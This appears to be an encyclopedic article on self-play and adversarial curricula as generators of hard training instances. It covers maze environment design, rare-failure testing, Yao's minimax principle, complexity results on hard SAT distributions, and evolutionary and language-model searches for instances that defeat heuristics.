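# Self-play and adversarial curricula as generators of hard instances for learning agents

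## Learners, their training problems, and the opponents who choose them

Self-play and adversarial curricula train a machine-learning agent on problems that another process picks because the agent handles them badly. In self-play, the agent or an earlier version of it acts as the opponent or generates the problems. In an adversarial curriculum, a program called the adversary is rewarded for some measure of the agent's failure, and it keeps changing the training problems as the agent's weaknesses change. Programmers have used self-play to teach computers board games since the 1950s, and researchers later applied the idea to mazes, simulated robots and language models.

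An *instance* is a single concrete problem, such as a maze, a board position or a logical formula. A *generator* is any process that produces instances, and the agent's *training distribution* gives the probability of each instance being produced. An agent learns to do well on instances that are common in this distribution, but it may learn almost nothing about the rest.

### Good on average, bad on rare inputs

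Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from rewards. *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques and colleagues, 2020) uses grid mazes in which the agent has to find a goal but sees only the squares near it. The developer leaves open where the start, the goal and the blocks go. Each way of filling in these free parameters gives one *level*, the usual word for an instance in this line of work. A *policy* is the agent's rule for choosing actions from what it has observed. The *return* is the total reward from one attempt, with the reward at step t multiplied by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ is usually a little below 1. If reaching the goal earns 1 and γ is 0.99, a path of 20 steps gives a return of 0.82, a path of 60 steps gives 0.55, and an agent that never arrives gets 0.

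The simplest generator scatters the blocks at random. Sampling levels from a fixed distribution that does not depend on the learner is called *domain randomization*. Dennis and colleagues found that agents trained this way coped well when a test changed only the number of blocks, but solved 0% of their trials on two hand-built tests, Labyrinth and Maze. Random scattering hardly ever produces a corridor. If each square has a one in four chance of holding a block, a particular straight wall of ten blocks appears in about one in a million levels.

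A policy's *average-case* performance is its expected return over a distribution of levels, and its *worst-case* performance is its lowest return on any level. If returns lie between 0 and 1, a layout that appears once in a million levels changes the average by at most a millionth, so training that maximizes the average gives the agent almost no reward for learning it. The average is still a sensible target when the training distribution matches the conditions of use and failures do little harm. Dennis and colleagues acknowledge that their methods may be unnecessary when the designer can model the test conditions accurately, as in many games.

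Some failures do serious harm, though, and are hard to find because they are rare. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, trained an agent to keep a simulated humanoid body standing. After 300,000 training episodes, it fell about once in 110,000 attempts. A tester who ran 110,000 random episodes would still have a 37% chance of seeing no falls. In general, it takes at least 1/ε random trials to be confident that a failure rate is below ε, so a car maker that can tolerate one at-fault crash per 100 million miles has to drive at least that far to be confident that its cars meet that limit.

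The same researchers then built an adversary to search for falls. They trained a predictor of failure on records of earlier, weaker versions of the agent, which had fallen more often. The adversary drew a batch of random starting postures, ran the agent only from the one the predictor rated most dangerous, and repeated this until the agent fell. The median search took 33 episodes. In a driving simulator it took 5, compared with about 1,000 for random testing. The method relies on weaker versions failing in ways related to the final one, so it could miss a failure peculiar to the final agent. Still, the rate of one fall in 110,000 applies to random starting postures and is a poor guide to what an opponent could do.

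Testers of language models use much the same reasoning. *Human-on-the-Bridge* (2026), a paper on evaluating AI agents, describes red teaming (deliberate attack by people or other models) as essential for finding failures that ordinary use may not reveal. It also criticizes testers for often doing it only once instead of repeating it across versions.

An algorithm's average running time can also hide very slow inputs. Bogdanov and Trevisan (2008), in *Average-Case Complexity*, consider an algorithm that takes n² steps on every input of length n except one, where it takes 2ⁿ. If all 2ⁿ inputs are equally likely, the slow one adds only about one step to the average. On a machine where every run takes the square of its original time, that same input raises the average to about 2ⁿ. They prefer Leonid Levin's definition, which requires slow inputs to become rarer as they get slower. Under it, the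 probability of a run longer than T is at most a polynomial in n divided by some fixed power of T.

Even Levin's definition allows an algorithm to do terribly on some inputs as long as they are rare, and how rare they are depends on who chooses them. Levin also proved that one particular distribution removes this allowance. For every problem in NP (roughly, the problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly), if an algorithm does well on average under that distribution, then some algorithm does well on every input. But for an agent that keeps changing, it is hard to find such a distribution that a computer can sample from.

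### Choosing instances as a game

Suppose one player, the solver, picks an algorithm, and another player, the chooser, picks an instance. The solver pays the cost of running that algorithm on that instance, and the chooser gains the same amount. Since one side's gain is exactly the other's loss, the game is *zero-sum*. A small version needs only four numbers:

| Cost to the solver | Instance X | Instance Y |
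|---|---|---|
| Algorithm 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Algorithm 2 | 3 | 2 |

A solver who has to commit to one algorithm should choose algorithm 2, which never costs more than 3. A chooser who has to commit openly to one instance should choose Y, where the solver's best reply costs 2. If both play their best, the cost is 3 when the solver commits first and 2 when the chooser does.

The gap closes when both sides can randomize. If the chooser sends X with probability q, the expected cost is q + 4(1 − q) = 4 − 3q for algorithm 1 and 3q + 2(1 − q) = 2 + q for algorithm 2. Both equal 2.5 at q = 0.5. Any other q gives one of the algorithms an expected cost below 2.5, so half X and half Y is the hardest distribution. If the solver plays algorithm 1 with probability p, the expected cost is 3 − 2p on X and 2 + 2p on Y, and both equal 2.5 at p = 0.25. With these probabilities, the solver guarantees an expected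 cost of at most 2.5 and the chooser guarantees at least 2.5, whatever the other does, so 2.5 is the *value* of the game.

John von Neumann proved in 1928 that every zero-sum game with finitely many options has such a value. Write C(p, q) for the expected cost when the solver mixes according to p and the chooser according to q. The *minimax theorem* then states that

min over p of max over q of C(p, q) = max over q of min over p of C(p, q).

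In 1977 Andrew Yao applied the minimax theorem to algorithms. A randomized algorithm is a random choice among deterministic ones, and an input distribution is a random choice among instances. The theorem then gives *Yao's principle*: the worst-case expected running time of the best randomized algorithm equals the expected running time of the best deterministic algorithm on the hardest input distribution.

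A randomized solver's expected cost on its worst instance is at least its average cost over any distribution of instances, which is at least the average cost of the best deterministic algorithm in its mix. A distribution that is hard for every deterministic algorithm therefore gives a lower bound on the worst-case expected cost of every randomized one. This argument needs no game theory. *Minimax Principle*, a set of University of Waterloo course notes, calls it the easy direction and reserves Yao's name for the stronger claim that, for some distribution, the bound equals the lowest worst-case expected cost a randomized algorithm can achieve. That equality fails in some models of randomized computation, and some games with infinitely many strategies have no minimax value.

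For someone who wants to train an agent, the table is less reassuring than the theorem. The hardest distribution is an even mix of X and Y, on which every algorithm has an average loss of 2.5. Either instance alone is easier: a solver that has adapted to Y has a loss of 2, and one that has adapted to X has a loss of 1. But doing as well as possible on the mix doesn't make a solver robust. A learner could settle on algorithm 1 and stop improving, since no other algorithm does better on the mix, and a chooser who then switched to Y would raise its loss to 4. If each side just replies to the other's last choice, they cycle: the solver uses algorithm 1, the chooser sends Y, the solver switches to algorithm 2, the chooser sends X, and the solver goes back to algorithm 1.

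A frozen agent is easier to attack than one that can adapt, because the attacker doesn't need to vary the starting conditions. Uesato and colleagues point out that the fastest way to make a frozen agent fail is to find the starting condition with the highest chance of failure and keep repeating it.

Which instances are hardest also depends on the standard of success. Ben-David and Blais (2020) observe in *A New Minimax Theorem for Randomized Algorithms* that, in Yao's setting, the hard distribution changes with the amount of error the solver may make. Inputs that are as hard as possible for a solver that must usually be right can be trivial for one that only has to do slightly better than a coin flip. They prove that for yes-or-no functions, under many measures of complexity, some distribution is hard at all error levels at once. Their result shows only that such a distribution exists, and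 a generator tuned to one pass mark may well be useless at another.

The larger obstacle is the size of the game. A ten-by-ten grid in which each square is either open or blocked has 2¹⁰⁰ layouts, about 10³⁰, and there are even more possible policies. The full table of policies and layouts is too large to write out and solve, so researchers instead train a second program to find layouts the agent handles badly while the agent learns to handle them better. The minimax theorem guarantees that the finite game has an equilibrium, but not that two learners adjusting in small steps will reach it. Dennis and colleagues prove that their agent would have the smallest possible worst-case regret (its shortfall from the best achievable return) if training reached a suitable equilibrium, but they acknowledge that such training may not converge.

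### Opponents, designers and problem writers

Different kinds of opponents can choose a learner's training problems, and each kind can go wrong in its own way. In a game, the opponent chooses moves. The rules limit those moves and define failure, since one side wins what the other loses. The problem the learner faces is, in effect, the opponent's whole strategy.

An environment designer changes the world around the agent, for example by placing blocks or altering the forces on a simulated robot. In a maze, the designer can block every path to the goal, and it has an incentive to do so if its only reward is the agent's low score. Dennis and colleagues show such a designer producing mazes with unreachable goals, from which an agent learns nothing.

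A problem writer produces a symbolic task, such as a formula, a programming exercise or a mathematics question, and often a way to check the answer. When one model both writes and solves the problems, the two roles are usually called *proposer* and *solver*. An added risk with written problems is that the question may be ambiguous or the answer key wrong, in which case the solver loses reward for a correct answer.

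### Checkers and backgammon

Self-play began with games, where the rules limit the problems an opponent can pose. Samuel (1959), in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers*, reported that a computer could learn, in 8 or 10 hours of machine time, to play better checkers than the person who had programmed it. One version of the program, Alpha, adjusted its scoring of board positions after every move, while its opponent, Beta, kept the same scoring for a whole game. If Alpha won, Beta took over Alpha's scoring. If Beta won, Alpha got a black mark, and after three of these the program zeroed the most heavily weighted term in Alpha's scoring to keep it from staying stuck. After 28 games the program approached what people described as better-than-average play. However, Samuel called the learning "quite erratic" and attributed this partly to bad play by the opponent, which led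 to wrong corrections. The program also still couldn't win a certain ending with two kings against one.

Gerald Tesauro's backgammon program TD-Gammon made the case for self-play much stronger. *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* (Tesauro, 1995) describes how a neural network with random initial weights chose the moves for both sides and learned from the results. After 200,000 games it roughly matched his earlier program, which had learned from expert games. A later version, with some hand-made features added, lost a 40-game session to the former world champion Bill Robertie by a single point. Tesauro partly credited the dice, which lead to varied positions. He warned that without them, a self-playing program might explore only a small part of the game and develop a terrible strategy that looks fine when it plays itself.

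Pollack and Blair (1998), in *Co-Evolution in the Successful Learning of Backgammon Strategy*, tested how much the learning algorithm had mattered. They replaced it with a very crude method that added noise to the current champion's weights, played the altered copy against the champion, and shifted the champion 5% of the way toward any challenger that won. After 100,000 generations, the resulting player won 40% of its games against PUBEVAL, a moderately good public program. They also compared self-play with training against fixed opponents. Learning started fast and tapered off against a weak fixed opponent, and started very slowly against a strong one. Self-play worked better than either, apparently because the opponent improved along with the learner and kept the chance of winning near 50%.

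Pollack and Blair were nonetheless wary of generalizing from backgammon. They wrote that self-playing learners usually develop "eccentric and brittle strategies" that do badly against experts. They modeled training as a game between a teacher, who gains by exposing weaknesses, and a student, who gains by avoiding correction, and argued that the pair can settle into what they called *mediocre stable states*. In chess, for instance, both copies might steer every game toward a draw. Neither has anything to gain by changing, so their weaknesses remain until they face a different opponent. Does training against an adversary produce an agent that new adversaries can't easily beat, or a contest that cycles, stalls or never finishes?

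## What it means for a problem to be hard for a given solver

Whether a learner can run out of hard problems depends partly on what "hard" means. An instance is hard for a solver if the solver gets it wrong or runs out of time. No instance or finite list of instances is hard for every solver, because a programmer can write a solver that stores the answers. A distribution is hard for a solver if the solver often fails on instances drawn from it, even if other solvers usually succeed. A much stronger claim is that one distribution is hard for every *efficient* solver. A solver is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length (*polynomial time*).

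Even if every solver has a distribution of instances that defeats it, there may be no single distribution that defeats them all. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, every move loses to another, but no move beats all the rest. Cryptography needs a single distribution that works against every efficient attack, because people generate their secret keys before they know which attack they will face. Bogdanov and Trevisan write that every definition of security requires that any efficient attack succeed only with very small probability. An adversary that generates training instances has an easier task because it can examine the learner first.

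### Satisfiability

The clearest results concern *SAT* (satisfiability), the problem of deciding whether a logical formula can be made true by setting each of its variables to true or false. For example, "(x or y) and (not x or y)" is satisfiable because setting y to true makes it true. Adding "and (not y)" makes it unsatisfiable.

A formula with 100 variables has 2¹⁰⁰ possible assignments, but checking any one of them is quick, so SAT belongs to NP. It is also *NP-complete*, meaning that a computer can quickly translate any NP problem into a SAT formula. An efficient algorithm that was right about every formula would therefore solve every NP problem efficiently, and NP would equal P, the class of problems that efficient algorithms can solve. Most researchers believe that P ≠ NP, but the question was still open in late November 2026, as The News International noted in *AI and P vs NP problem*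 (2026). The claim that SAT is hard in the worst case is therefore an assumption, and most of the theorems below depend on it or on something stronger.

Even if SAT is hard in the worst case, most formulas may be easy. In *Report on Generic Case Complexity*, Gilman, Miasnikov and colleagues (2007) give a very simple algorithm for 3-SAT, the version in which each clause joins three variables or their negations. It picks three particular variables and looks for all eight clauses that combine them with different negations. Any assignment violates one of the eight, so a formula that contains them all is unsatisfiable. If one is missing, the algorithm gives up. The share of formulas it settles still approaches 100% as the formulas get longer, at least given how Gilman and colleagues write and count formulas. Almost all long formulas drawn at random in this way would therefore be easy for this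 solver.

### A formula about the solver's own errors

A generator that can examine the solver does much better. Gutfreund, Shaltiel and Ta-Shma (2007), in *If NP Languages Are Hard on the Worst-Case*, proved that if P ≠ NP, such a generator exists for every polynomial-time solver that answers "yes" or "no" to SAT formulas. The generator also runs in polynomial time, and for infinitely many formula lengths, the solver errs on its formulas with probability at least 1/6.

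The idea is to translate the statement "B fails on some formula of length n" into a SAT formula and give that formula to B. One obstacle is that B might answer "yes" to everything. All its errors would then be on unsatisfiable formulas, and no one knows a short way to prove in general that a formula is unsatisfiable. The statement would not be in NP, so the translation into SAT would not work.

Gutfreund and colleagues avoid this problem by wrapping B in a search that has to produce an assignment. The search first runs B on the whole formula and stops if B outputs "no". If B outputs "yes", the search sets the first variable to false and then to true, and runs B on both resulting formulas. It keeps one for which B outputs "yes" and moves on to the next variable. If B outputs "yes" for at least one formula at every step, the search ends with a full assignment, which it checks.

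Sometimes B answers "yes" to a formula and "no" to both of its halves. At least one of these three answers must be wrong, because a formula is satisfiable exactly when at least one of its halves is. The search has no quick way to tell which answer is wrong, so the method returns up to three candidates instead of one proven error.

The statement now becomes: "some formula of length n is satisfiable, but the search using B does not find a satisfying assignment for it." This is in NP, because anyone who has the formula and a satisfying assignment can check the assignment, run the search and watch it fail. Call the translated SAT formula Φ, and suppose the statement is true, so that Φ is satisfiable. Running the search on Φ has three possible outcomes:

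1. B answers "no" to Φ. This is an error, and Φ is the hard instance.
2. B contradicts itself along the way. At least one of up to three formulas is an error.
3. The search satisfies Φ. The assignment then spells out a satisfiable formula x of length n on which the search fails. Running the search on x can't succeed, so either B wrongly answers "no" to x, or B contradicts itself on up to three formulas of length n.

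The assumption that P ≠ NP is needed only to guarantee that the statement is true for infinitely many n. If the search failed at only finitely many lengths, a programmer could store the answers for those lengths and have an efficient algorithm for SAT. Gutfreund and colleagues add that their method finds errors even if P = NP, as long as B is not a correct solver.

The figure is 1/6 because the sampler may have six candidates for a given length and picks one at random. Candidates have either length n or the greater length of Φ, so three may be short candidates from one run and three may be long ones from another. For randomized solvers, the journal version proves an error rate of just over 3%, without trying to optimize the constant. Vereshchagin (2011), in *Improving on Gutfreund, Shaltiel, and Ta-Shma's paper*, says their argument gives 1/6 − ε for randomized solvers, for arbitrarily small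 ε, and raises this to 1/3 − ε.

An error rate of one third is modest, since a coin flip would be wrong half the time. Gutfreund and colleagues left open whether the rate can be raised close to one half. A solver that has to produce a satisfying assignment can be made to fail more often. The first version of Vereshchagin's paper proved that some samplable distribution makes such a solver fail with probability at least 1 − ε. The revision dropped the result because Gutfreund had already published it in 2006.

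### What the sampler has to spend

The sampler needs more computing time than the solver B. If B takes nᵃ steps on inputs of length n, the sampler's time bound is n to the power d·a², where d is a constant. The exponent contains a² because the sampler has to run B on Φ, which is itself long. Φ describes a whole run of the search, including B's own steps, so its length is a power of nᵃ, and running B on it raises that length to the power a. Even if d were only 1, a solver that takes n² steps would require a sampler that takes n⁴, which is a million times slower at n = 1,000. For a solver that takes n³ steps, the factor would be 10¹⁸.

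So each efficient solver has an efficient sampler of instances that are hard for it, but no single polynomial bounds the running time of all these samplers. Suppose a developer retrains B until it does well on its hard distribution. The new version is also an efficient solver, so by the theorem it has a hard distribution too, which may take more computation to sample. If P ≠ NP, this can repeat indefinitely. Gutfreund and colleagues describe their result as ruling out Super-Heuristica, a world in which SAT is hard in the worst case but one efficient solver does well on every efficiently samplable distribution. The result does not rule out Heuristica, where every such distribution has an efficient solver but different distributions may need different solvers.

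The theorem partly answers whether a solver can be robust against all adversaries. A SAT solver that withstood every efficient generator would imply P = NP. But the theorem concerns solvers that accept inputs of any length, and the errors could occur at lengths no one will ever use. It doesn't apply to a network that only reads mazes of up to ten by ten squares, because there are finitely many such mazes. It also doesn't guarantee that an adversary can find errors if its compute budget is smaller than the solver's running time.

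The sampler also needs the solver's code, because Φ encodes the solver's computation. Gutfreund and colleagues cite a 2006 result by Albert Atserias that partly removes this need. A generator can find hard instances for a circuit (a fixed network of logic gates) using only the circuit's outputs on inputs the generator chooses, though the proof requires the circuit to be small.

A *refuter* is an efficient program that finds a flawed solver's errors. In *Constructive Separations and Their Consequences*, Chen, Jin and Williams (2022) prove that if certain well-known hard problems have no efficient algorithm, as most researchers believe, then every efficient algorithm that attempts them has a refuter. Some of these problems probably lack short proofs for their answers, so the refuter could output an error without being able to check it.

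Other problems have no refuters of this kind. One example is deciding whether a string is *incompressible*, meaning that no much shorter program can print it within a certain time limit. A solver that always answers "no" is wrong on every incompressible string. But a fast program without randomness can't print a long incompressible string, because the program would itself be a short description of it. Random guessing finds one easily, since most strings are incompressible. Chen and colleagues also show that, under plausible conjectures, some problems in NP but outside P lack refuters. A search that finds no errors is therefore weak evidence that a solver has none.

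### One distribution for every solver

Gutfreund and colleagues construct a single sampler that works against every efficient solver, provided the sampler may run for slightly longer than polynomial time. It picks a random program from the start of a list of all possible programs, runs it, and outputs the formula it prints. The portion of the list it draws from grows very slowly with the input length n, so it eventually includes the sampler tailored to any given solver. As the portion grows, the chance of picking that tailored sampler shrinks, so the solver's guaranteed error rate falls toward zero, though as slowly as one likes. Unless SAT is easy in the worst case, every efficient solver errs at least this often at infinitely many input lengths. The method is impractical for making training data because nearly all the programs it runs are useless.

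No one yet knows whether a polynomial-time sampler can do the same. Goldberg, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *The Gap Between Average-Case and Worst-Case Complexity*, list the 2007 theorem as a partial result but note that its hard distribution may depend on the algorithm. They also review proofs that several of the most direct methods can't settle the question unless some widely held beliefs about complexity are false.

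### Generators that supply the answers

The sampler built from Φ outputs formulas without labeling them as satisfiable or unsatisfiable. Many training methods need these labels to check the learner's answers. Yehuda, Gabel and Schuster (2020), in *It's Not What Machines Can Learn, It's What We Cannot Teach*, proved a limit on generators that provide such labels. The limit applies to *NP-hard* problems, which are at least as hard as every problem in NP, and it assumes that NP ≠ coNP. The class coNP contains the problems whose "no" answers have short proofs. If NP and coNP were equal, every unsatisfiable formula would have a short proof that it is unsatisfiable, which most researchers doubt.

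Suppose an efficient generator tosses some coins and outputs a formula labelled "unsatisfiable". Anyone who has the record of the coin tosses can rerun the generator and get the same formula and label. If the labels are always correct, the record is a short proof that the formula is unsatisfiable. The same goes for formulas labelled "satisfiable", so every instance the generator can produce has a short proof of its answer. If NP ≠ coNP, this can't be true of all SAT formulas, so the generator must miss some of them, and classifying the ones it does produce is not NP-hard.

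Yehuda and colleagues also ran an experiment on the database problem of deciding whether one query's results are always contained in another's. A theorem prover labelled a small set of query pairs, and the researchers made 99 more from each pair by rewriting it in ways that preserve the answer. After training on 15 million examples, their neural networks averaged 94.2% accuracy on new pairs made by the same procedure. Accuracy fell on the complete set of about 537 million pairs of a certain small size, where always answering "no" would have scored above 90%. It was lower still on fresh random pairs with equal numbers of both answers. The networks had apparently learned some quirk of the rewriting. The queries had a fixed maximum size, so the experiment doesn't test the theorem, which is about inputs of growing length. But it shows how a test set can hide poor accuracy on other inputs when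 it comes from the same generator as the training data.

A problem can be difficult without being NP-hard. The question "does this number have a factor below k?" has short proofs for both answers, yet factoring large numbers is still very difficult for ordinary computers. Yehuda and colleagues construct an NP-hard problem for which the first bit of the input almost always reveals the answer when the instances come from any efficient labelled generator. They designed the problem to have this property, and they only conjecture that many others behave in a similar but milder way.

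The limit also matters much less if the learner has to find a solution instead of answering "yes" or "no". In *Hard instances for satisfiability and quasi-one-way functions*, Bogdanov, Talwar and Wan (2009) built a sampler that outputs a formula on which a given solver fails, along with a satisfying assignment. They modified Φ so that, after the solver fails at one length, the formulas for greater lengths remain satisfiable. Then either the solver eventually satisfies one of them, which reveals its earlier failure, or the sampler assembles a satisfying assignment from the smaller cases. For any fixed time limit, they also give a single sampler that defeats all solvers within that limit, though the sampler itself may need longer. All the intended formulas are satisfiable, so labelling them is trivial and the difficulty lies in finding the assignments. Pass and Venkitasubramaniam review a related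 result without the time limit. If NP is hard on average, some efficient sampler produces only true statements for which no efficient algorithm can find the proofs.

A generator also doesn't need to know the answers to its problems if something else can check the solver's work. It can pose any formula, and a short program can test the assignment the solver returns. Yehuda and colleagues note that their theorem doesn't cover methods that need no labels, such as reinforcement learning. But such a checker can only confirm success. When the solver returns nothing, the formula may be unsatisfiable or the solver may be weak. Similarly, an agent may fail in a maze only because the goal is unreachable.

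A slow exact solver can settle both cases, and it lets the designer draw formulas from any distribution. However, its running time limits how many problems it can label and how large they can be. Yehuda and colleagues assumed that exact solvers need exponential time. In October 2026 OpenAI said that its models had disproved the exponential time hypothesis, a conjecture that rules out much faster methods for 3-SAT. Science Official reported that independent researchers were still examining the claim (*OpenAI Claims AI Disproved 30-Year-Old Computer Science Assumption*, 2026). Even if the disproof holds, a polynomial-time exact solver would require P = NP. Labelling a few examples slowly and using fast rewrites to generate more doesn't help either, because the original limit then applies to the rewritten examples.

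### Short lists that defeat every small circuit

A short list of inputs can be hard for an enormous number of solvers at once. Lipton and Young proved this for circuits in *Simple Strategies for Large Zero-Sum Games with Applications to Complexity Theory* (1994). They measure a circuit's size s by the number of bits needed to describe it, so there are about 2ˢ circuits of size s. Suppose every circuit that is right on all inputs of length n has size at least 27ns. Then, for large enough n, some list of 9s inputs is hard for every circuit of size s, in the sense that each circuit gets at least one sixth of the list wrong. For s = 1,000, a list of 9,000 inputs would be this hard for all of the roughly 2¹⁰⁰⁰ circuits.

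The proof uses the same game between algorithms and inputs as Yao's principle, with a penalty of 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. Suppose some random mix of small circuits were right clearly more than half the time on every input. Then a majority vote among a modest number of them would always be right. The circuit that computes this vote would be smaller than the smallest correct circuit, which is impossible. So on some distribution of inputs, every small circuit is wrong nearly half the time.

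If we draw k inputs at random from that distribution, the probability that a given circuit's error rate on the sample is lower than its true rate by δ or more is at most e^(−2kδ²). Once k exceeds s·ln 2/(2δ²), the expected number of circuits whose error rate falls that far is below 1. Some list of k inputs therefore exists on which no circuit's error rate is δ or more below its true rate.

None of this gives a practical way to find the list. The proof draws inputs from an ideal distribution over all 2ⁿ of them, and computing that distribution means solving a game in which the opponent has 2ˢ strategies. Lipton and Young show that a machine could find the list if it could guess one and then check it against all small circuits at once. That places the task in the class Σ₂ᵖ, whose problems involve one exhaustive search nested inside another and have no known efficient method. Gilman and colleagues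 describe a similar limitation in work by Nancy Lynch, who proved that every yes-or-no problem outside P has an infinite set of inputs that is hard for all efficient algorithms. Her construction runs through every possible algorithm, and as of 2007 Gilman and colleagues knew of no practical alternative.

Gutfreund and colleagues' sampler is efficient because it only has to find inputs that one particular solver gets wrong. Every circuit up to a certain size gets some inputs on Lipton and Young's list wrong, but a circuit roughly n times larger can get them all right, so larger solvers would require a longer list.

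## Programs that search for hard combinatorial problems

Gutfreund and colleagues' sampler encodes a SAT solver's own computation to find formulas on which the solver fails, and it needs far more computing time than the solver. In practice, researchers usually search by trial and error. They generate an instance, run the solver on it, measure how badly it does, and change the instance to make the result worse.

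Most of this work concerns *combinatorial* problems, where the solver must pick the best of a finite but enormous number of options. In the *travelling salesman problem* (TSP), the solver looks for the shortest round trip through a set of cities. In the *knapsack problem*, it picks the most valuable set of items that fits within a size limit. In *bin packing*, it packs a set of items into as few bins as possible. Exact methods are often too slow for large instances, so people use *heuristics*, fast rules that usually give good answers but not always the best one.

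### Scoring an instance

The usual measure of difficulty is a ratio:

R = cost of the heuristic's solution ÷ cost of the optimal solution.

A ratio of 1 means that the heuristic found an optimal solution. The *optimality gap* is R − 1, so a tour 10% longer than the shortest one has a gap of 10%. If the goal is to maximize value, R is instead the optimal value divided by the heuristic's value. Exact solvers always end with the right answer, so researchers measure their running time instead.

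Computing optimal solutions is the bottleneck in searching for instances on which a heuristic does badly. The search needs one for every instance it scores, but people use heuristics because optimal solutions take too long to compute. Karimi, Bostandoost and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness Starts with the Objective*, report that existing tools for finding worst cases take minutes to hours even on small instances. These tools can still be worth using. One of them, MetaOpt, found a traffic pattern on which a heuristic in Microsoft's network served 40% less demand than the optimal solution. But most of them also need a mathematical model of the heuristic, and *Robust Heuristic Algorithm Design with LLMs* (2025) reports that language models could not supply one without extra help. Scoring instances by running time has a similar problem, because the search slows down as it finds harder instances.

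A designer can avoid computing the optimum by building each instance around a known answer. *Roughly Polynomial Time* (Faragó, 2016) gives a general way to do this for large instances of yes-or-no problems, but the limit that Yehuda and colleagues proved for labelled generators still applies.

### A knapsack that defeats a greedy rule

Suppose a knapsack has capacity B. One item has size 1 and value 2, and the other has size B and value B. A common greedy rule packs items in order of value per unit of size, which is 2 for the small item and 1 for the large one. It therefore packs the small item first, and the large one no longer fits. The packed value is 2, while the optimum is B. The ratio of the optimum to the greedy result is 5 at B = 10 and 500 at B = 1,000, and it grows without limit as B increases.

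An evolutionary search could find this instance without knowing the rule. It makes random changes to a population of instances (*mutation*) and keeps the ones with the highest ratios (*selection*). Suppose the capacity is 10, the small item is as before, and the other item has size 6 and value 3. Both items fit, so the greedy rule packs them both and the ratio is 1. Raising the second item's size to 7, 8 or 9 leaves the ratio at 1, so selection doesn't favor these mutations and the search can reach size 10 only by chance. At size 10, the items no longer fit together and the ratio jumps to 1.5. The ratio then rises with the large item's value, to 3 at a value of 6, 5 at a value of 10, and 9.5 at a value of 19. Above 20, the large item becomes the denser one, the rule packs it first, and the ratio falls back to 1. To reach ratios much above 10, the search has to increase the knapsack's capacity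 as well.

A simple repair to the greedy rule is to compare its packing with the single most valuable item and keep whichever is worth more. If every item fits on its own, the repaired rule achieves at least half the optimal value, so an adversary cannot push the ratio above 2. It also solves the two-item instance optimally, which shows that an instance that is very bad for one heuristic can be trivial for a close variant. The original rule still does well on more ordinary problems. Gungordu, Xiong and Fekri (2026), in *MOSAIC*, ran it on 500 test instances with 50 items each and found an average gap of about 0.6%.

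### Sorting networks and their parasites

In *Co-evolving Parasites Improve Simulated Evolution as an Optimization Procedure*, Hillis (1990) evolved solvers and test cases together. The solvers were *sorting networks*, which are fixed sequences of comparisons. Each comparison swaps the numbers in two positions if they are in the wrong order. The aim was to sort 16 numbers with as few comparisons as possible. The best known design had 65 comparisons in 1962 and 60 by 1969.

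At first, Hillis evolved 65,536 sorting networks on a grid for up to 5,000 generations and scored them on random test cases. The best network used 65 comparisons. After the first few generations, almost all the working networks passed most of the tests, so the tests did little to distinguish better networks from worse ones. The population also got stuck on a few imperfect designs.

Hillis then added a second population, called parasites. Each parasite was a group of 10 to 20 test cases, and its score was the number of cases that the network at the same grid position failed to sort. When many networks shared a flaw, parasites that exposed it scored well and spread, which lowered the scores of networks with that flaw. Runs with parasites produced a network with 61 comparisons and showed no sign of getting stuck, even after tens of thousands of generations.

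The result was still one comparison longer than the best human design, and Hillis had given every network the 32 opening comparisons that most of the best known designs share. The paper also reports only the best network of each kind. Generations with parasites took less computing time, which made longer runs practical and may explain part of the improvement. The population kept changing, but two adapting populations can also change by cycling through earlier solutions without improving.

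Sorting networks are unusual because testing can settle whether the final network is robust. A network that sorts all 65,536 sequences of sixteen 0s and 1s will sort any sequence of sixteen values, so no adversary can find an input that it gets wrong.

### Mapping where heuristics fail

In 2006 Jano van Hemert used an evolutionary algorithm to generate SAT formulas and TSP maps that took existing solvers unusually long to solve. With Kate Smith-Miles, he later evolved TSP maps that were easy for one solver and hard for another, to learn which features of a map caused the difference. This work contributed to *instance space analysis*, which describes each instance by a few numbers, such as how clustered its cities are, and plots it as a point. The researcher then marks the region where each algorithm does well. Empty regions show which kinds of instance the benchmark lacks, and the researcher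 can evolve new instances to fill them.

A search that rewards only difficulty tends to explore very little of this space. Gungordu and colleagues reimplemented Smith-Miles and van Hemert's 2011 algorithm to target two simple tour-building rules. Limited to 5,000 heuristic runs on 50-city maps, the algorithm produced instances that filled 3.4% of a grid of possible feature values. A 2022 method that keeps the best instance found in each grid cell filled 25%, with instances that were about as hard.

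Other researchers trained neural networks to produce instances. In 2019, Jiaxuan You and colleagues introduced G2SAT, which learned from real SAT formulas to generate similar ones. Their main aim was realism. In 2022, Simon Geisler and colleagues showed that small changes to SAT and TSP instances could make neural solvers fail. They chose changes that kept the correct answer known. In the same year, Zeyang Zhang and colleagues trained a neural TSP solver on maps whose cities they had moved to make the current solver do worse.

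### Language models that write instance generators

The searches above mostly change numbers, such as the coordinates of a city. FunSearch, a system that Google DeepMind introduced in 2023, uses a language model to change programs instead. *The Art of Being Difficult* (Nikoleit, Anand and colleagues, 2026) uses FunSearch to find hard instances for well-known algorithms. Each program prints one instance. The system runs the target algorithm on that instance, computes the score and stores the program in a database. It then picks a stored program and prompts the language model to improve it. The prompt never includes the scoring code. The researchers simplify the best programs by hand, try to prove something about them, and sometimes put the simplified versions back into the search.

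This method was compared with a local search that adds random noise to a list of numbers and usually keeps changes that raise the score. The two middle columns give the best score from 30 trials.

| Target | Best earlier bound | Local search | Language model | After human editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best Fit for bin packing | 1.3 | 1.478 | 1.497 | 1.5 |
| Hierarchical clustering | 1 | 1.36 | 1.538 | 1.618 |
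| Rounding algorithm for the gasoline problem | 2 | 2.11 | 3.05 | 4.65 |
| Nemhauser–Ullmann algorithm for knapsack | 2 | 1.93 | 647 | no limit |

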